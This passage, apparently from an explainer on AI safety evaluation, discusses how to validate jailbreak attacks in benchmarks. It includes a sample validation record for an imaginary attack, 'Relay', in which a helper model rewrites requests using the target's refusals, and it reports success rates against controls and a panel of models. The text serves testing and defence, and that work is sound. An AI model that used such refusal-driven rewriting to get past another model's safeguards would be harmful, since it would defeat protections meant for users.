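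MLCommons runs the same attacks on every system in its jailbreak benchmark. This makes the results comparable but doesn't guarantee that the attacks are strong. Against the larger models, the attacks did no better on average than plain requests. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has shown how much new attacks can add to existing ones, but it published that work as a lesson for evaluators and set no threshold.

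Methods from the UK AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* series could support a stricter standard. In July 2025, the institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments, which examine how well a test brings out a model's abilities, and a statistical framework for assessing models used as judges.

### A validation record

A project can put the evidence for an attack in one short record. The report template from Inspect Evals is a good starting point. It has columns for the measured result, reference result, difference, sample size and standard error, followed by the software versions, run dates and cost. An attack also needs entries for its helper model, controls and panel. Here is a record for an imaginary rewriting attack called Relay.

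| Entry | Relay, version 2-A |
|---|---|
| Source | A 2025 paper and one fixed version of its released code |
| Method | A helper model rewrites the request, using the target's last refusal |
| Departures | New helper model, because the provider retired the original. The paper and the code give different temperatures. The port follows the paper, and the other value changed the success rate by less than 2 points |
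| Tests | Passed the scripted targets and token checks. The helper refused 9 of 300 requests, which count as failures but have their own column. No faults in 60 outputs read by hand |
| Judge | Fixed model version. Readers found real successes in 55 of 60 accepted requests and 3 of 60 rejected ones |
| Reproduction gap | On an open-weight model with 300 requests: port 70.0%, original code with the new helper 71.3%, paper 78% |
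| Positive controls | 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, 0 of 20 clean twins, 5 of 8 documented natural weaknesses |
| Panel | 91%, 70%, 44%, 12% and 1% on five models. Plain requests with the same budget: 38%, 15%, 9%, 3% and 1% |
| Stronger attacks | An adaptive search reached 83% on the third panel model |
| Budget | At most 20 calls each to the target, helper and judge per request |
| Supported claim | A target resists this technique within 20 attempts per request |
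| Next check | After any change, or in three months |

The original code with the new helper falls 6.7 points short of the paper, so the port accounts for only 1.3 points of Relay's 8-point shortfall. The two versions disagreed on 24 of the 300 requests, so the 90% interval for their difference runs from about −4 to +1 points. That range is within a tolerance of 5 points, so the port passes. Allowing for the judge's errors, the port's success rate on that model is closer to 66% than 70%.

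The controls are less reassuring. Suppose a new target has a 50% chance of having a weakness that Relay should find, and Relay doesn't find it. Based on Relay's results on the planted weaknesses, the chance that the target has the weakness falls to 9%. Based on its results on the natural ones, the chance falls only to 27%, and it could be as high as 42% because that estimate rests on just eight weaknesses.

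If Relay never succeeds in 300 requests to the new target, the tester can report that result with the budget and add that the same attack succeeded on 44% to 91% of requests to three of the reference models. These results don't show that the target resists jailbreaks in general, because an adaptive search succeeded almost twice as often as Relay on the one model where the developers ran both.
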